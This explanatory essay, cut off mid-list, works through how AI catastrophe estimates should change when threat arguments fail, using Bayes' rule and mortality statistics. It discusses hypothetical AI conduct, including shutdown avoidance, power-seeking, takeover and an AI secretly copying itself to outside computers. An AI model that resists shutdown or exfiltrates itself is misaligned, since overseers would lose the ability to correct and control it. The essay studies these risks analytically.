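# Updating AI risk estimates when specific threat arguments are retired

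## Threat arguments, threat mechanisms and what it means to retire one

Many people who work on artificial intelligence, and some who only forecast it, estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. These estimates usually rest on particular accounts of how it would happen, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping a small group create a plague. Critics refute some of these accounts, and others stop fitting the systems that companies build. If one of the accounts behind an estimate fails, how much should the estimate fall?

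When a reason for a risk estimate fails, the estimate could drop to almost nothing if that was the only reason. It could also stay the same, since people sometimes give reasons that their estimates don't depend on. Most cases are somewhere in between, and working out how far the estimate should move requires knowing how much each reason contributed to it.

A *catastrophe estimate* is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, by any route, within a stated period. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and argues from the premise that a permanent loss of human power to machines would qualify.

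A *threat mechanism* is one specific way in which the catastrophe could come about. A *threat argument* is a chain of reasons for thinking that a threat mechanism is real or likely. Carlsmith's report contains one of each. In the mechanism, AI systems have objectives that nobody intended, seek power over people because power helps with almost any objective, and end up holding it for good. The argument for expecting this by 2070 has six premises:

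1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
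4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the premises rough probabilities and arrived at about 5%, but by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. An argument like this can fail even if the mechanism remains possible. For example, if the incentives in the second premise turned out to be weak, the argument would fail at that premise, but somebody might still build such a system out of curiosity.

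The 5% covers only the futures in which all six premises hold, and Carlsmith says there are other ways to worry about AI. A full catastrophe estimate has to include those as well, along with a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the catastrophe comes by some mechanism not on the current list. The catch-all includes both known mechanisms that the estimator left out and *unconceived alternatives*, serious possibilities that nobody has yet formulated. Giving it a number is awkward because no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

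### What kind of number this is

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares this figure with modern estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Graunt measured a frequency, and anyone with the same records could repeat the count, whereas a catastrophe estimate is a degree of belief, or how confident a person is given what they know.

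Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count. They can look for a reference class, meaning a group of past events similar enough to learn from, but the estimate depends heavily on which one they choose. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected candidate classes and found that they gave starting probabilities for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Estimates circulating in 2026 vary even more widely. Those below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed an expert panel in May and June, and from three journalistic accounts of "p(doom)", the common slang for such an estimate: Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

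| Whose estimate | Chance of what | By when | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "doom" | not stated | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | under 5% | Harford |
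| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | within a decade | over 10% | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | "doom" | not stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | catastrophic outcome | not stated | 10–25% | Axios |
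| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | human extinction | not stated | over 80% | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | human extinction | not stated | over 95% | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "doom" | not stated | 99.99% | Axios |

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to one person and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to another. More than half of these figures also have no deadline, so strictly speaking they are not yet catastrophe estimates. But differences in wording can hardly explain the whole gap between 2% and 99.99%.

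Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor support that criticism by arguing that forecasters have neither a suitable reference class to count from nor a reliable theory to calculate with. The Cosmos Institute essay adds that nothing outside the forecaster's own judgment constrains the number, so a forecaster can replace one causal pathway with another and keep the total the same, or even raise it.

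That is a serious objection to using the numbers in policy, but a weaker one to asking how they should change. Even if a forecaster has no good grounds for choosing 20% over 10%, staying at 20% after giving up their only reason for it is clearly a mistake. Rules for revising estimates cannot supply a correct starting figure, but they can limit how freely a forecaster replaces one pathway with another, because they require the forecaster to say how much each pathway contributed before it failed.

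### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Two rows of the table differ only in what they assume. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives 10% if AI comes to match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and 2% if it remains a capable assistant. These are *conditional probabilities*, meaning that each is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. They can be combined into a single figure by multiplying each by the probability of its assumption and adding the results. Someone who accepted both numbers, and thought the two scenarios equally likely with nothing in between, would arrive at 6%. Carlsmith's argument also uses conditional probabilities. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, and the product of all six is the probability that every premise is true.

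Bayes' rule uses conditional probabilities to revise a belief when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E), the denominator, is the overall probability of the evidence, calculated by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis being considered by its likelihood and adding up the results.

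A hypothesis becomes more probable if it made the evidence more likely than the competing hypotheses did on average, and less probable if it made the evidence less likely. Evidence that was equally likely on every hypothesis changes nothing, even if it is striking. A year in which nothing goes badly wrong with AI is almost as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming in 2060 as if none is coming, so it should barely change an estimate of the risk for the century.

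Under Bayes' rule, a catastrophe probability of exactly zero, which the Cosmos Institute essay attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen, can never rise, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The sum in the denominator must also include every hypothesis, since omitting one amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The catch-all hypothesis covers the possibilities missing from the list, but it needs a likelihood too, and it is hard to say what one should expect to see if the real danger is something nobody has described.

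### Four ways for an argument to retire

Applying the rule to a failed argument requires knowing what the evidence against it was. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red, and someone therefore believes it is red. If the painter says it is white, this *rebuts* the belief, since it is evidence that the wall is not red. If somebody instead points out a red lamp shining on the wall, this *undercuts* the belief. White and red walls would both look red under that lamp, so the wall's appearance is no longer a reason to think that it is red or that it is not.

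A threat argument is *refuted* when investigation shows that its mechanism does not operate, which is rebuttal in Pollock's sense. For example, Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI that fired every nuclear weapon on Earth would probably still not exterminate humanity. Humans are too dispersed for the more than 12,000 warheads to reach everyone directly, and the explosions would raise less ash than the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all the farmland.

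The finding that nuclear winter would "most likely" not cause extinction still leaves some chance that it would. Vermeer's team also deliberately considered only extinction, not the collapse of society, so for anyone who counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, the finding retires only part of the mechanism. The same team could not dismiss engineered pandemics or the mass production of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects to the framing, arguing that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could kill off the population by simpler means. That reply does not dispute the physics of nuclear winter but proposes a different mechanism for extinction.

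An argument is *undercut* when its reasons stop supporting its conclusion but the mechanism remains possible. One example is the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence does not bring control by itself. People will also shape many aspects of the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

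The point about mice is a pure undercutter, and leaves open whether advanced AI would take control. The point about steering weakens the analogy but is also modest evidence for human control, so it is partly a rebuttal. Carlsmith adds that whether such control would be adequate is a substantially further question, and still worries about powerful new agents on other grounds. Objections often mix undercutting and rebuttal in this way, so a person revising an estimate has to judge how much of each is present.

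*Inapplicable* arguments may be sound, but they concern systems that engineers no longer build. One such argument is that a machine that single-mindedly maximizes a goal its programmers wrote out in full would sacrifice anything they forgot to mention. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their tendencies in training, and nobody writes out their goals in this form. Carlsmith, who set out to take account of the rise of machine learning, avoids relying on models of "utility function maximization". An argument may be inapplicable only temporarily, because engineers could return to the old design or training could produce something that behaves like it.

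Finally, advocates may have *abandoned* an argument, meaning that they stopped using it although nobody refuted it. One example is the argument that AI will improve itself so fast that a single system or company dominates the world before others can react. Carlsmith gives this scenario less attention than earlier writers did and denies that the case for concern depends on it, but that does not show that it cannot happen. Abandonment by itself is weak evidence about the risk, because advocates may have found a flaw that they never published, or found that another argument persuades more people. Abandoned arguments also come back. In 2026, Axios listed AI that builds stronger versions of itself among the main feared pathways.

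### A running example

Suppose a person has described three threat mechanisms, A, B and C, and holds the following probabilities for a fixed period, say until 2100. The numbers are invented, and the letters don't stand for particular dangers.

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe by mechanism A | 8% |
| Catastrophe by mechanism B | 4% |
| Catastrophe by mechanism C | 3% |
| Catastrophe by some other mechanism (catch-all) | 5% |
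| No catastrophe | 80% |

The catastrophe estimate is the sum of the first four entries, 20%. Each entry is the probability that a catastrophe happens by that mechanism, which is less than the probability that the mechanism is real. A future in which A is a real danger but people contain it is part of the other 80%.

The entries can be added because they are mutually exclusive, meaning that no future falls under two of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts, found that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those chances add up to at least 180%. They are still consistent with one another, because one disaster can belong to several kinds of risk and more than one can strike in five years, especially when the study's bar for catastrophe is fairly low. *Prioritizing Risks from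 AI* gives the examples of over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The overall chance of catastrophe therefore can't be calculated from such a list alone.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, which prevents double counting. The running example uses the same rule, so a catastrophe in which A and B both play a part counts under A.

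Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are exhaustive without a catch-all, since every such killing is either intended by someone or not. Categories as broad as "unintentional" also include scenarios that nobody has thought of. A list of specific mechanisms needs a separate entry for those scenarios, and in the example that entry makes up a quarter of the total.

The breakdown matters because the total alone does not determine how a person should respond to news. Another person might also say 20%, but have 19% on mechanism A and 1% on the catch-all. A proof that A cannot operate would leave that person with only a small catch-all to worry about, while the first person would still have B, C and a sizeable catch-all.

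## How much probability one refuted mechanism removes

Suppose someone proves that mechanism A cannot cause a catastrophe, and both of the people who say 20% accept the proof. The one with 19% on A and 1% on the catch-all should fall to about 1.2%. The one in the running example, with 8% on A, should fall to about 13%. Simply subtracting A's share gives nearly the same results, 1% and 12%. The small differences depend on how A's share is redistributed among the remaining possibilities.

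### Striking one entry from the list

The proof rules out every future in which A causes the catastrophe. In the running example, those futures held 8% of the probability. The remaining futures held 92%, and their probabilities must now sum to 100% because one of them will happen. If the proof was equally likely to turn up in each of them, Bayes' rule multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/0.92.

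| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by mechanism A | 8% | 0% |
| Catastrophe by mechanism B | 4% | 4.3% |
| Catastrophe by mechanism C | 3% | 3.3% |
| Catastrophe by some other mechanism (catch-all) | 5% | 5.4% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 87.0% |

The new estimate is 12/92, or 13.0%. In general, if P is the catastrophe estimate and p is the entry for the refuted mechanism, the estimate becomes

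(P − p) / (1 − p)

Seven of A's eight points go to "no catastrophe" because it was already by far the largest entry. The catch-all gains less than half a point.

A forecaster who feels that the danger must now lie somewhere else may move A's share to the catch-all, which keeps the estimate at 20% by raising the catch-all from 5% to 13%. Bayes' rule allows this only if the proof was 2.6 times as likely to appear if an undescribed catastrophe was coming as under any other remaining outcome. Refutations are sometimes evidence about B, C or the catch-all, but a forecaster who thinks so needs a reason.

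### Dangers that would each be enough

The table works because no future falls under two entries. People often consider dangers one at a time instead, and ask how likely each would be to cause a catastrophe within the period if nothing else did so first. Call that probability q. These probabilities overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. If the mechanisms are independent, meaning that whether one operates has no bearing on whether another does, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. The catastrophe estimate is whatever remains:

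P = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If three independent mechanisms each have a 50% chance of occurring, the estimated risk is 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%. Refuting one lowers the estimate to 75%, refuting a second lowers it to 50%, and refuting the third lowers it to zero. The estimate falls by 12.5 points, then 25, then 50, because each refutation doubles the chance that none of the mechanisms occurs, from 12.5% to 25%, 50% and 100%.

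A forecaster can therefore reasonably keep a high estimate after losing one of its main supports. Someone at 95% who gives up an independent mechanism with a q of 50% should move to 90%. A critic who expected the estimate to collapse would be wrong about the arithmetic. This holds only when the estimate depends on several mechanisms. If A alone has a q of 94%, a forecaster at 95% should fall to about 17% when A is refuted.

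People seem to find this kind of problem hard. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. In the paper's first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The experiment tested spending decisions, so it doesn't directly show how people revise beliefs. But in both cases the effect of removing one danger depends on the other dangers, and the participants misjudged that dependence.

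### What mortality statistics can teach

Demographers have long measured how much a cause of death matters by calculating how long people would live without it. *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy*, a recent study, describes the usual method, which sets deaths from that cause to zero at every age, keeps the death rates from all other causes unchanged, and recalculates life expectancy. People who would have died from that cause remain at risk from all the others.

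Eliminating a cause of death often adds less to life expectancy than one might expect. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, an American newborn had a 22% chance of eventually dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease. ITIF's *Eliminating cancer deaths generate 186 trillion total economic benefits* (2026), a summary of an economics working paper, reports that ending US cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths over 35 years and save 380 million years of life. That is about 12 years for each death averted, or roughly three years per person when averaged over everyone, including the 78% who would have died of something else. *A Competing Risk Analysis of Women Dying*, a study from Ghana, finds that removing all infectious causes of death, the largest group there, adds 6.8 years to a woman's life expectancy at age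 15.

The share of a catastrophe estimate that a refutation removes depends on the period the estimate covers. With no deadline, the share can be zero, just as eliminating cancer wouldn't lower anyone's chance of dying eventually, which is 100%. Suppose the three mechanisms at 50% cover a century, and the danger from each is constant over that time. Over the century, refuting one lowers the estimate from 87.5% to 75%, a fall of one seventh. Over the first decade, it lowers the estimate from 19% to 13%, a fall of almost a third, because the other two are less likely to cause a catastrophe in that shorter time.

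The demographic method assumes that causes of death are independent, but they often aren't. A smoker saved from lung cancer may also have a weak heart, and would then gain fewer years than calculated. *Life expectancy improvement for multiple cure distributions* lists research that tries to correct for such links. AI dangers can also have common causes, in which case a finding about A also gives some evidence about B.

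Death statistics also record what killed people, and leave out what would have killed them a year later. A list of exclusive mechanisms has the same gap, so it's worth separating the claim that A does not operate from the claim that A is not what happens first. Take the three mechanisms at 50% again, and suppose none tends to be faster than the others. Each has about a 29% chance of being the one that causes the catastrophe. Here are three things a forecaster might learn about A:

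| News about A | New estimate |
|---|---|
| A cannot operate at all | 75% |
| A will not be what happens first, for some unknown reason | 82% |
| B would always strike before A had the chance | 87.5% (no change) |

The middle row comes from putting A's 29% into the formula for exclusive entries, which keeps the futures in which B strikes first and A would have followed. The top row is lower because a proof that A cannot operate also rules out those futures, all of which are catastrophes. In the bottom row, the forecaster has learned only about the order of events, so A's entry falls, B's rises by the same amount, and the total does not change. For example, someone who stops worrying about an AI takeover because terrorists with AI-designed viruses would cause a catastrophe sooner has no reason to lower their estimate of the total risk.

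For low estimates the difference is small, because few futures would have a second catastrophe if the first were removed. In the running example, A accounts for 8 of the 20 points, or 40% of the danger. If the dangers are independent and A's share is constant over the period, the chance of avoiding catastrophe without A is 0.8 to the power 0.6, or 87.5%. The estimate then falls to 12.5% instead of 13%.

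### When the argument fails but the mechanism may not

Critics refute arguments far more often than they refute mechanisms. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that covers this case, although they had the opposite kind of argument in mind, one that concludes a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their test case was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Write X for the catastrophe and S for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

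P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

A published risk estimate is normally only the first of these terms, P(X | S), because it can't fully account for mistakes in the argument behind it. Suppose a report gives a disaster a one in a billion chance, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

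They note that doubt lowers very high estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument implies a 99.99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The estimate should then be about 99.2%. This leaves about a 0.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe, roughly 80 times the 0.01% implied by the argument alone.

Threat arguments about AI are much less secure than physics calculations, so the second half of the formula, which covers the cases where the argument is unsound, matters more. Suppose a person puts the total risk of catastrophe at 20%. They give a certain threat argument a 30% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 50% if it is. The argument then contributes 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points. The other 5 points must come from the 70% of cases in which the argument is unsound, so the risk in those cases is 5/70, or about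 7%. This is the person's new estimate if the argument is refuted.

That 7% includes every other mechanism, along with the chance that the same mechanism operates for reasons the argument missed. Ord and colleagues warn that the risk given an unsound argument is generally the hardest term to judge, but one can at least check it against the other terms. If this person would still say 20% given an unsound argument, they would also have to say 20% given a sound one, so the argument never affected their estimate. If they would say 65% given a sound argument, its failure should leave them below 1%.

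### The power-seeking theorems

Arguments that AI systems will seek power usually start from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that tend to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue it.
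- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Some researchers have tried to support such claims with mathematical proofs. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. In one example the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has several connected states, while shutdown leads only back to itself. Turner's group proved that, across the different ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states, keeping more options open is the better choice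 at least as often as keeping fewer. Shutdown closes off all other options, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. The group conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is different from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent may want to stay switched on so that it can save the whales, which is compatible with the theorem.

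The next objection is that designers could easily avoid the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem favours going there over entering either room. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being switched off concedes that the number of available states is a poor guide to what clever agents do, and the original argument depended on counting those states.

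Finally, how an agent would act with reshuffled values is little evidence of how it will act with its own. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Showing that an AI system could easily have had the wrong values requires some account of how it acquires values in training, which the model omits. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), makes the related argument that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design these systems, so at most they show that designers should use some judgment.

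These objections seriously weaken the theorems as evidence for catastrophe. They do not show that AI systems won't seek power, and Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish that they will. The argument is therefore mostly an undercut, with a little rebuttal. For the rebuttal, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, for sensible moral reasons. But one answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act.

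Anyone who relied on the theorems should return to the estimate they would have had without them, like the person whose estimate fell from 20% to 7%. If the objections only lowered that person's confidence in the argument from 30% to 10%, the formula would give 11%. Someone who worries about power-seeking for other reasons, and never gave the theorems much weight, should barely change their estimate.

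### Chains and lists

The theorems support only part of the case for catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six premises, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. In a list of mechanisms, any one is enough. If three independent claims each have a 50% probability, the conclusion has a probability of 12.5% when it requires all three and 87.5% when it requires only one. Refuting one claim lowers the first figure to zero and the second to 75%.

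In 2021, before he raised his total, Carlsmith gave his premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. The product is 5.1%. Lowering the probability of any premise lowers the product in proportion, and rejecting a premise entirely makes the product zero. If Thorstad's objections lowered the probability of the fourth premise, that some deployed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage, from 65% to 30%, the product would fall to 2.4%.

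Even so, Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI doesn't need all six premises to hold. Someone could accidentally deploy a dangerous system even if deploying it never looked attractive. Systems that don't meet his definition, such as those with weaker planning, might also seek power. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases.

If the extra is 1.5 points, his estimate for power-seeking was about 6.6%. Removing the six-premise scenario would leave about 1.6%, by the formula for exclusive entries. This fits his remark that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that a premise was false. The effect also depends on which premise is false, since curiosity could lead people to build such systems even if incentives were weak, but not if building them were impossible.

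How an argument is divided into premises also affects how much a refutation seems to remove. Carlsmith's appendix contains a three-premise version with no separate premise about incentives. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. Discovering that the incentives are weak takes the product to zero in the long version. In the short version, it lowers the probability of the middle premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. By Carlsmith's rounded figures, that premise would still have a probability of about 15% without strong incentives. Since the discovery is the same in both cases, the zero must come partly from how the long version is divided.

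*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that presenting the argument as a chain of premises may bias people towards low estimates of the risk. It compares this with a concern of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought a list might be more natural than a chain. Carlsmith acknowledges that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. But he adds that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some conclusions do need many things to go a certain way.

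The risk of AI catastrophe can be analyzed by listing ways it could happen or ways humanity could survive. Critch and Tsimerman list five pathways to catastrophe and point out that humanity must prevent all of them to survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts instead from a two-premise argument that AI will destroy humanity and describes four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises fails. Destruction then requires all four stories to fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of coming true, the chance of destruction would be about 6%, and refuting one would double it. Refuting an argument can therefore raise a risk estimate if the argument was a reason to expect survival.

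Most full estimates mix the two forms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula that starts as a chain and then forks:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. A takeover goes well only if the AI is both well aligned with human interests and willing to accept correction, and p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities that these conditions fail. If all four are 50%, the total probability of a bad outcome is 18.75%. Setting p₃ to zero removes one of the two failures and leaves 12.5%. Setting p₁ or p₂ to zero removes the whole risk, because both failures depend on them.

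Mechanisms on a list can share a step like this even if the list doesn't show it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that to become existential, a disaster has to spread, outrun attempts to stop it, and then defeat attempts to preserve or rebuild civilization. They argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that pathway, but that we must check for other routes and shared weaknesses before judging the overall risk. In the running example, if A and B both depend on survivors being unable to rebuild, and someone shows that survivors could, the estimate drops by 12 points instead of 8, to 9%.

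## What a refutation implies about the other dangers

Showing that survivors could rebuild civilization eliminated mechanism B along with A, because both needed the same step. Evidence is rarely this clear-cut. A finding that eliminates A may only weaken B, have no bearing on C, and be unlikely even under the hypothesis of no catastrophe. Applying Bayes' rule therefore requires estimating how likely the evidence is under every hypothesis, including "no catastrophe". Striking out A, which lowers the estimate in the running example from 20% to 13%, gives the right answer only if the evidence was equally likely under all the remaining hypotheses.

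### Three ways to lose the same mechanism

In each version below, the evidence rules out A, so its likelihood under A is zero. The other likelihoods are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| Hypothesis | Before | Shared premise: likelihood | After | Mild surprise: likelihood | After | Strong surprise: likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
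| Mechanism B | 4% | 0.5 | 2.2% | 1 | 5.3% | 1 | 7.7% |
| Mechanism C | 3% | 1 | 3.4% | 1 | 3.9% | 1 | 5.8% |
| Catch-all | 5% | 0.8 | 4.5% | 1 | 6.6% | 1 | 9.6% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 1 | 89.9% | 0.8 | 84.2% | 0.5 | 76.9% |
| **Catastrophe estimate** | **20%** | | **10%** | | **16%** | | **23%** |

With the shared premise, multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 2, 3, 4 and 80 for the surviving entries, which add up to 89. The dangers make up 9 of the 89, or about 10%.

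A can happen only if the shared premise is true. Suppose the same holds for half of the ways B could happen, and the forecaster guesses that it holds for a fifth of the catch-all, the dangers nobody has described. Evidence that the premise is false could not turn up in any of those futures, so the likelihood of that evidence is 0 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.8 under the catch-all. The risk estimate therefore falls further than it would if only A were ruled out.

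For the mild surprise, suppose A requires AI systems to be bad at understanding people, and they then learn to understand people years earlier than anyone expected. This eliminates A, but such fast progress also leaves less time to prepare for the other dangers, so it is somewhat more common in futures that end badly. The estimate still falls, though only to 16%.

The strong surprise is evidence that a forecaster who expected safety would have been unlikely to predict. Suppose engineers catch an AI system secretly copying itself to outside computers. They suspect the fault behind mechanism A, investigate, and prove that this fault can neither explain the copying nor cause a catastrophe. The copying is still unexplained, and unexplained copying is twice as likely if one of the other dangers is real as it is if none of them is. The estimate therefore rises to 23%, even though one mechanism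 has been ruled out.

The rise comes from the copying, not the proof. If a forecaster already raised their estimate when the copying came to light, raising it again would count the copying twice. The proof on its own should lower their estimate.

In the running example, the total rises only if the evidence was less than 0.6 times as likely under "no catastrophe" as under the surviving dangers. That threshold is the share of the original danger that survives, 12 points out of 20. For the person with 19% on A and 1% on the catch-all, only one twentieth survives, so the total rises only if the evidence was less than one twentieth as likely under "no catastrophe" as under the catch-all.

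### How critics choose their targets

The likelihoods also depend on how the refutation came about. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Each is equally likely to go free. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. The jailer could have named somebody whatever a's fate was. If the jailer tosses a coin when b and c will both die, the jailer was only half as likely to name b if a goes free as if c does, so a's risk is still 2/3. Striking out the possibility that b goes free and treating the other two as still equally likely would wrongly lower that risk to 1/2.

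Simple removal works only under a condition called *coarsening at random*. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) defines this to mean that a given report must be equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather infrequently.

A critic of threat arguments can resemble the jailer in the three prisoners problem. Suppose a critic is sure to refute exactly one of A, B and C, and picks at random among those that are not going to cause a catastrophe. If no catastrophe is coming, or if the real danger is something undescribed, the critic has three possible targets and picks A a third of the time. If the real danger is B or C, the critic has only two and picks A half the time. After A is refuted, the estimate therefore falls to 16% rather than 13%, and B's entry rises from 4% to 6%, because the critic could have chosen B and did not.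 The 13% figure would be right if the critic had set out to test A and would have published the result either way.

### The dispute over specifying human values

Since 2023, AI researchers have been arguing about an update of this kind. They disagree about what the good behaviour of language models implies about the danger from AI, given that some older arguments seemed to predict worse behaviour.

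In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from the middle of it, and the machine throws her out. The wish specified a distance but didn't include the conditions that she be alive and unhurt. Adding those conditions would still leave others out, because people value a great many things.

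Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares applied the same idea to AI. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* warned that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, which might poorly match what its makers intended. In a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop, which he might score at −10, or somebody's death, at −1,000,000. The broom also has no reason to stop, because even if it assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full, another bucket might raise that figure slightly.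 Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Soares did not expect programmers to write out human values by hand. In the talk, he compared the problem to recognizing cats, which computers can learn to do from examples even though nobody could define a cat in code. He thought it plausible that a system could learn what people value in a similar way, but nobody yet knew how to build one.

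GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, did not behave like the broom. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what its users meant. That October the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should conclude that *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, was easier than it had thought. Barnett's argument depends on keeping three things apart:

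- An AI system may understand what people value.
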